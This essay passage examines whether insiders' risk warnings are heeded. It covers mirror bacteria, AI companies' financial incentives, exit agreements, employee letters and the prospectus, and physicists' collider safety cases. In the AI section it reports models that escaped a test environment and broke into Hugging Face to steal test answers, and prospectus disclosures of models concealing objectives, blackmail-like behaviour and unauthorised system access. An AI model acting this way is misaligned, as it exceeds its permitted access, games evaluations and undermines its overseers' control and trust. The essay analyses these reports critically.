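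The people closest to the work were slow to see the danger. Ornes describes a workshop in February 2019 at which some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists picked mirror bacteria as an exciting idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, who was there. He added that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended. That December the foundation gave Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs $4 million to work towards a mirror cell (Dillon, 2019, *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*). Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but the technology then seemed too remote to worry about.

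The warning came from the edge of the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with an interest in catastrophic risks, had begun funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological dangers. In February 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman raised the same worries with ecologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him. A larger group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the hypothesis.

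Most of the 38 were sceptical at first. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, saw no problem because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps, in which cells detect an invader using receptors that are themselves handed. Kate Adamala, who had shared a foundation grant for mirror-cell research, said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first. Devaraj, Isaacs and Glass also signed, and the group published a 299-page technical report for others to check.

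Some specialists remain unconvinced by the warnings about mirror life. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that a few antibiotics might work, but not that anyone could protect every affected species. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" in nature. Scientists can narrow the disagreement by testing mirror molecules on immune cells, and grants now exist for this, but the decisive experiment would require a mirror organism.

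Even so, the warning got results within two years. Ornes reports that UNESCO recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells and that large funders, including the Sloan Foundation, ruled out paying for work that would lead to one. The US government's July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research also lists mirror life. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who gave the warning don't believe anybody is still trying to make mirror bacteria.

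They had asked their field to give up fairly little. Drug makers want mirror molecules, which chemists can produce without mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on most of that work or on building cells of normal handedness. Adamala's own laboratory kept working on cells of normal handedness. Henderson (2026) reports in *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch* that in the summer of 2026 the laboratory unveiled SpudCell, an artificial cell that can grow, copy its genome and divide. Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38, says that making mirror life would take both mirror ingredients and a recipe for a synthetic cell. SpudCell surely brings that recipe closer, so exempting this work made the warning easy to accept but left some of the risk in place.

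Agreement breaks down where stopping would mean giving up more. Adamala would stop short of making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry can. By July 2026 scientists still hadn't agreed on whether to allow them.

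### Why some warnings worked

| Warning | Who gave it, and where | What heeding it would have cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race, 1945 | Seven project scientists, in secret | A change of war plans for a nearly finished weapon | Rejected in ten days |
| Bankers' pay, 2005 | One economist, in public | Profits and bonuses throughout finance | Dismissed by leading officials |
| HBOS, 2004 | One manager, inside the bank | Slower growth than rival banks | Lost his job |
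| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven biologists, in a journal | Months of delay, shared by all | Pause, then rules |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists, in a journal | A distant goal with few practical uses | Funding refused |

Warning as a group and to an outside audience probably helps insiders more than standing or documents do. A superior can dismiss one employee but can't dismiss 38 researchers in nine countries who have published their reasoning. Franck had a Nobel Prize, and Rajan was one of the best-known economists in the world, but their standing wasn't enough. Exxon's scientists gave their managers excellent projections of global warming, and that wasn't enough either.

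How little is lost by stopping seems to me the most important of these differences on paper. The argument over ribosomes is better evidence of its importance, because there the same scientists, with the same standing and the same report, have not secured agreement.

Both successful warnings also came from people proposing to restrict their own work, so they had fewer opponents to persuade. Because the two cases share so many features, we can't tell from them which feature mattered most.

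Remembered cases are also a biased sample. Suppose insiders give 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are right. If people remember 90% of the correct warnings and 5% of the mistaken ones, they will remember 90 correct warnings and 45 mistaken ones. Two-thirds of the remembered warnings will then be correct, but an official who receives a new one should give it only a 10% chance of being right. If house prices had levelled off gently in 2006, few people would now have heard of Rajan's paper or Moore's dismissal. Asilomar is a rare warning that stayed famous after the danger shrank, probably because the scientists' restraint was itself remarkable.

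A warning with a 10% chance of being right can justify a pause of a few months if the harm would be enormous. The same chance is a much weaker reason to shut down a whole industry. Officials could learn how much weight such warnings deserve by recording them as they arrive and checking years later how many came true, although a warning that people heed may never be tested. For example, we won't find out whether Esvelt or Perrin was right about mirror bacteria if nobody builds one.

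## What AI developers and their employees gain, say and disclose

The biologists who renounced mirror bacteria gave up a distant goal with few practical uses. People who build the most capable AI systems would give up far more by stopping, yet many of them say publicly that their product could kill everybody. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. NASA's managers, by comparison, put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000.

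Estimates like Amodei's don't rule out understatement. An executive can give high odds of catastrophe for the industry while believing that their own company lowers them. A company can also be frank about risks in the distant future but vague about those of the model it currently sells.

### What a high estimate would cost

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. It shows how much money now depends on the company continuing to build. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) cites an investor who put Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The table's 2025 revenue figure comes from *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*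 (PYMNTS, 2026), and the valuation from *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |
| Revenue per employee | $6.6 million |
| Cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | over $130 billion |
| Computing commitments | $637 billion to about $800 billion |
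| Possible value when listed | up to about $2 trillion |

Taking all its models off the market would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion a week at the third-quarter rate. Many customers can cut their spending quickly, but the company owes minimum payments for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. Some obligations are easier to end. For example, either side can cancel a deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice.

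Competition adds to the pressure. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models and that those models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. OpenAI is preparing its own share sale, reportedly at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that *vest*, or become the employee's own, after a set time. Employees who leave early lose their unvested shares. Fortune (2026) estimated Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's wealth at $15.5 billion and reported his concern that so much money could make it harder to keep employees who care about the company's mission. One job candidate wrote in an anonymous post that they had told Anthropic's interviewers they would not be happy if the stock went to zero.

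Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of money on its board. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors. But the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

The payoff gap is as wide here as in any other industry. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But AI developers' incentive to understate risk differs from that of the hypothetical plant owner, who needed a low estimate to keep a regulator from closing the plant. An AI company does not face closure by a regulator if its chief executive estimates a one in ten chance of extinction.

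An AI developer can lose money if one of its models is found to be dangerous. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after American officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. AI developers therefore have more reason to understate the danger of the model they are about to release than the danger of AI in general.

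### How OpenAI discouraged criticism

For years OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, traces the practice back to at least 2017. Staff who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose any shares they held, including vested ones. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in May 2024 that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because of the agreement or because they had no complaints.

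The LessWrong post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement. Suppose 100 out of 500 had serious criticisms and the agreement silenced 90 of them. The public would hear from 10 critics and might conclude that 2% of former staff were worried, when the true share was 20%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and safety at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign, saying he wanted to keep the right to criticise the company, although he had no particular criticism in mind yet. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated his shares at $1.7 million to $2 million, so losing them would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. A confidentiality agreement from when he joined still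 restricted him.

Within days of Piper's report in Vox, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so. It also promised to release most of them from the agreement and to drop the clause from its standard exit terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known that the agreements allowed the company to take back shares. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of these provisions and signed off on them. Anthropic also stopped using non-disparagement terms, which it had included in some severance agreements.

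The threat of losing their shares may have silenced fewer people than it seems. One former employee who had signed wrote under the LessWrong post that financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They thought three other things discouraged criticism more: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people's colleagues and research, and the wish to look like a neutral expert. Dropping the exit clause removed none of these pressures. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, thought the post interpreted one clause too broadly, and that the clause only stopped people from taking OpenAI's business relationships.

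On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous ways to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who disclose confidential information about risks. Five of the 13 worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the time, and four of those five signed anonymously. The fifth, Neel Nanda, still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Two of the former OpenAI employees who signed now work at Anthropic.

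### A resignation before the shares vested

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly on 7 September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He also wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had, but were racing because they believed no rival would be as careful.

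Coxon left Anthropic after four months and lost his shares, which vest after six. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Losing the shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from damage to a rival, but he had criticised OpenAI just as publicly. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would under pressure.

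Two Anthropic employees who kept their jobs supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, which studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, the pattern is the reverse of NASA's, where managers saw far less danger than engineers did. But this is one person's impression, and nobody appears to have measured it.

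Hubinger's figure also shows that a high estimate of the risk need not change much about what an employee does. Suppose someone with $2 million in unvested shares thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction, and that their resignation would lower it by one part in a million. Quitting would cost them $2 million and almost certainly make no difference. They and thousands of colleagues can honestly report the 10% and keep working, even if leaving together would substantially lower the risk.

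### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. A week later, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

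*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made that day, with 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Coxon. By the time Willison (2026) wrote about the letter in early August, there were 1,324. More than three-quarters of the first 1,134 gave their names, whereas only one of the five current employees had done so in 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the new letter, so signing it did not put their employees at odds with them.

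Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count of how many staff had signed by that evening, using employee numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most employees did not sign, though many may not have heard of the letter on its first day. Signing also doesn't mean that someone thinks the danger is high. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that the current pace was not yet dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI carelessly could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned slowdown would be better than a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, called the situation a "deadly race" and wanted companies to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

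To attract all three, the letter had to be milder than Gao's view. Its opening line describes a better future that is "not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal, complained that engineers would not describe a bridge that way if they thought it had even a 2% to 20% chance of collapse. Mowshowitz considers the vagueness deliberate and worth the extra signatures. A joint statement can therefore understate what many of its signatories believe, even if nobody wants to mislead.

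What the signatories were asked to support probably mattered as much as what they believed. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it. By the following July, models had improved and the Hugging Face break-in had happened, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, employees give up much less by supporting a request for tools that their companies might never have to use than by supporting a ban on the companies' main goal.

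Company leaders went further later in the year. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules for every company.

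### What Anthropic told investors

Companies usually have an incentive to understate risks, but in a prospectus their lawyers would rather list too many than too few, because investors can sue over a serious risk that was left out. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. It includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that conceal their objectives, and behaviour resembling blackmail. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case the model took administrator access and viewed somebody's personal information. The company said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

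The length of Anthropic's risk disclosure is weak evidence of candour. The filing warns that AI "could" pose such risks to humanity, which would be true whether the odds were 1 in a million or Amodei's 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is very high, argues that Anthropic downplayed it "quite a lot" by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating misaligned models as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. That is to be expected, because a prospectus is meant to protect people who buy the shares.

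### How insiders' estimates compare with other people's

Judging by the available figures, AI insiders give higher estimates of risk than outsiders do, unlike the industry toxicologists. However, the figures come from different questions and years. The best-known survey, AI Impacts' 2022 poll, received responses from 738 machine learning researchers at universities and companies. In a forecasting tournament the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and 80 specialists in various fields about threats to humanity.

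| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10% to 25% | AI destroys humanity |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Machine learning researchers (median) | 5% | Human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI |
| AI specialists in the tournament (median) | 3% | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |

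These estimates are imprecise. When AI Impacts asked other respondents specifically about extinction caused by people losing control of AI, the median rose from 5% to 10%. Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the answer. The survey's overall median also combines university and company researchers, so it doesn't show whether their answers differ by employer.

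Amodei and Hubinger are also not a random sample of AI employees. People who fear AI may have joined Anthropic to make AI safer, which would raise its staff's estimates, as the selection model predicts. Superforecasters have no shares or careers at stake, but they know less about the technology, and their estimates predate several years of rapid progress.

### Four explanations for what insiders say

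AI insiders may be understating the risk, exaggerating it, admitting a high risk while playing down their own company's part in it, or simply saying what they believe. Each explanation predicts different behaviour:

| Explanation | Statements | Conduct | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| They understate the risk | Low odds, especially from those with most to lose | Discourage staff from talking | Against rules that would expose the danger |
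| They exaggerate it | Higher odds in public than in private | Give up nothing on account of the danger | For rules that hurt rivals more |
| They play down their own part | High odds for AI, with rivals as the main problem | Race, and offer to slow down if everyone does | For rules that bind all companies |
| They are candid | The same odds in public and private | Accept costs and correct their own mistakes | For scrutiny of themselves |

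The first explanation fits the stated odds badly, since some of the highest come from people with the most to lose. It fits OpenAI's exit agreements and AI companies' lobbying well. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. That is a real concern, but the laws would also have made it safer for staff to contradict their employers.

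David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made the opposite charge. In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing of the most advanced models and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Costly rules can protect companies that can afford them, and a reputation for dangerous power may help sell a product. But exaggeration for profit doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his shares, or why Hubinger volunteered that his employer had no plan for superintelligence. Sacks could still be right about who would gain from the rules even if Amodei is sincere about the risk.

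Coxon's account of Anthropic fits the third explanation, and so does Marks's remark that companies keep building partly for fear of "less responsible" competitors. A company might think the chance of catastrophe is 12% if a careless rival leads and 10% if the company itself leads, and conclude that racing lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, the risk might rise to 15% even with the careful company in front, and the company would have added 3 points. The company would give alarming odds in both cases, so outsiders could not tell from them whether it was lowering or raising the risk.

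At most one company can be right that it is the most responsible, but each has an obvious motive to believe it is. Coxon also noticed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he said can help to justify pushing ahead. This kind of motivated reasoning lowers a company's estimate of the harm it does by taking part, while its estimate of the overall risk stays high.

The evidence for candour is mixed. OpenAI published an embarrassing account of the Hugging Face break-in and shut down the unreleased model involved. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. By late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold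 had been crossed. A company would benefit from understating the risk in this kind of judgment, and outsiders could not check OpenAI's.

Altman's denial about the exit agreements is the clearest case of documents contradicting an AI company's leader, though it concerned how OpenAI treated its staff, not the safety of a model. OpenAI changed its policy only after Piper published the terms.

The best explanation of how the leading companies behave is that they play down their own part, though some of their employees seem candid. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be a company that slowed down alone and stayed slow while its rivals advanced. OpenAI paused some training after the break-in, but on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators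 work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

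## When insiders were right that a risk was small

Nobody can yet say whether Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is too high or too low. The estimates for Challenger and Fukushima are easier to judge, but we know so much about them because disaster followed. If other managers gave equally low figures and nothing went wrong, no commission searched their files, so an argument about insiders that rests on famous disasters leaves those managers out.

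### One disaster among a thousand honest estimates

Suppose 1,000 facilities each honestly and correctly state that their risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year. Over ten years, the expected number of disasters among them is one (1,000 × 10 × 1/10,000). The facility where it happens will look absurd afterwards, because its stated odds suggested one disaster in 10,000 years and it had one within ten. Investigators may well also find an ignored warning in its files, but they won't search the files of the other 999 for comparison.

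Now suppose that ten of the facilities understate their risk a hundredfold.

| Facilities | Number | True yearly risk | Expected number with a disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an accurate estimate | 990 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
| With an understated one | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.96 |

A historian who studied only disasters would find understated risk in about half of them, although only 1% of all facilities had understated their risk. A disaster raises the chance that a facility's figure was too low from 1% to 49%, so the historian would be right to suspect a facility that had failed, but wrong to be equally suspicious of those that survived.

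Some of the evidence on insiders avoids this problem. The study of banks' loss estimates covered calm quarters as well as terrible ones, and counts of reactor accidents include the years without any. Such evidence is a better guide than Challenger or HBOS to how common understatement is. The disasters are more useful for showing how understatement happens, because the inquiries that followed made internal records public.

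### Counting false alarms

Another remedy is to collect warnings that proved wrong. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a book of case studies, all about dangers that authorities had been slow to act on. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and accepted that description for four of them.

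| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four cases were the cancer warning on saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, extra maize planting in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did little damage, and a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu. In that campaign, the US government set out to vaccinate everyone against a pandemic that never came. It stopped after vaccinating 40 million people, when doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, so responding to a false alarm can also cause deaths.

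An alarm counted as false only if it led to regulation and scientists were at least 67% confident that the suspected risk did not exist. Both conditions make sense in a study of regulation, but they lower the count. The scare over the MMR vaccine was false by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't qualify because no government restricted the vaccine. The second condition is hard to meet even for something harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the international agency that classifies carcinogens had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If half of the 32 undecided cases eventually met both conditions, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 20.

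Some verdicts are also debatable. The halt in American reactor building failed to qualify partly because nuclear electricity was expensive and its waste was a problem, but the cost of electricity has no bearing on whether engineers had judged the accident risk correctly. The count first appeared in an article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), and Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that it labelled highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

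Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify the cases differently. They also have a position to defend, since they want more precaution and conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". The people who alleged the false alarms had positions to defend too. A few writers supplied most of the 88 cases, which include global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Four out of 88 is therefore the share of these allegations that were right by a strict test, and it shouldn't be read as the share of all alarms that are false.

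### Whether a bomb would ignite the air

Physicists have several times had to judge whether their own experiments could destroy the world. Their arguments are a better test of insiders' judgment than a list of scares, because other physicists can check the reasoning.

In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, asked whether an explosion could start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. The losses were larger even when the scientists assumed dangerous values for the figures they were unsure of. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) considers their analysis fairly definitive, though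 the scientists allowed a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way. The oceans are safe by a huge margin. Even if they held 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of about 20 million megatons.

Arthur Compton, who headed the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not find any calculation that gave such a figure. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

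So Compton, an insider, seems to have overstated a catastrophic risk. His figure is more worrying as a standard of acceptable risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton apparently thought this was close to the most the war could justify.

### Strange matter at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm fears that it might create black holes. Wilczek said this was not credible, but added that the collider might conceivably produce *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet could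 attract a nucleus, absorb it and keep growing until it converted the whole Earth.

Wilczek thought such a disaster "not plausible", but a British newspaper ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven answered that there was "no chance" of disaster, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found such catastrophes "firmly excluded by compelling arguments". According to theory, strangelets were probably unstable, would almost certainly have a positive charge, and were very unlikely to form in such a violent collision. But nobody could reliably calculate the behaviour of a lump of several hundred quarks, so the reviewers also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused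 similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

Three physicists associated with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found a gap in this argument. A strangelet created on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before doing any harm, whereas one created in a head-on collision could be almost at rest. Their paper, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, relies instead on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Stars would eventually absorb any resulting strangelets and then explode, but astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often.

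Kent collected the upper limits that the two groups had placed on the risk from ten years of running RHIC. The last column multiplies each limit by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Evidence | Highest risk it allows | Average deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.1 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Stars, if the Earth's destruction is fast | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
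| Stars, if it is slow | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

These figures are upper limits rather than estimates of the risk, which is zero if current theory is correct, as Kent stresses. According to Physics World, the television programme *Horizon* nevertheless broadcast 1 in 50 million as a statistic, so outsiders could exaggerate the danger by misreading the insiders' work.

### What the physicists found reassuring

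Kent objected that physicists had treated these limits as sufficient reassurance, but he didn't argue that RHIC was dangerous. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, although their own limit was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time.

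No government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so Kent thought a limit allowing 120 deaths on average could not be enough by itself. British policy on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of killing perhaps five people below 1 in a million. The equivalent standard for killing everybody would be about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Alvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Supporters of the collider could have argued that its benefits justified some risk, but that is different from calling the risk negligible.

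The limits were also weaker than they looked. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) listed ways strangelets might evade them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that a strangelet that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth, but would usually decay in space before it reached a star. The Brookhaven reviewers accepted that such objections could invalidate the limits, so they removed the words about a comfortable margin and relied on the theoretical arguments. According to Kent, the US government had approved the experiments partly based on the first version of the review, and Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

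The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth*, described private discussions with colleagues about the danger. Most of these colleagues seemed to him more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. Some joked the matter away but insisted that biologists who manipulated genes needed oversight. This is one man's impression of people he doesn't name, though the changes between the two versions of the review partly support it. Calogero himself was not seriously worried about RHIC, because he trusted the experts' conclusion.

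Engelen, a CERN official, said in a *New Yorker* article excerpted by Physics Today (2007) that CERN staff had later been instructed to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. The probability may have been zero, but nobody had strong enough evidence to be certain.

### Black holes and the survival of the stars

The next worry was CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva. By 2001 theorists were suggesting that colliders might create microscopic black holes, which physicists could use to test Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate. Critics asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

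In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) summarise in *Probing the Improbable*:

- Several different theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost at once.
- Even if they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have created charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, where they have done no harm.
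- If they neither decayed nor kept a charge, any that could eat the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars. Astronomers can see that such stars have survived for very long periods.

Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns", and added that data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelets. The LHC's safety case was much better than the one RHIC had when it started.

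Both colliders have since run without harming the planet, but a clean record is weak evidence about the odds, as it was for nuclear weapons. Selection by outcome favours the insiders here, because nobody would survive to record an experiment that ended the world, so every experiment on record that people feared would do so must have turned out harmless.

The same problem affects the argument that the Earth has survived cosmic rays, since we could only observe a planet that had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it using the date of the Earth's formation. If cosmic disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below 1 in a trillion a year.

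### Why a stated one in a billion is too low

Mangano went much further in a talk at Oxford. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Ord and colleagues give a general formula for the doubt that also applies to Fouchier's 1 in 33 billion, namely that the reasoning behind such a figure might be wrong. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report can give only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The overall probability is

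P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in a million, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure.

| Risk stated in the report | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall risk |
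|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
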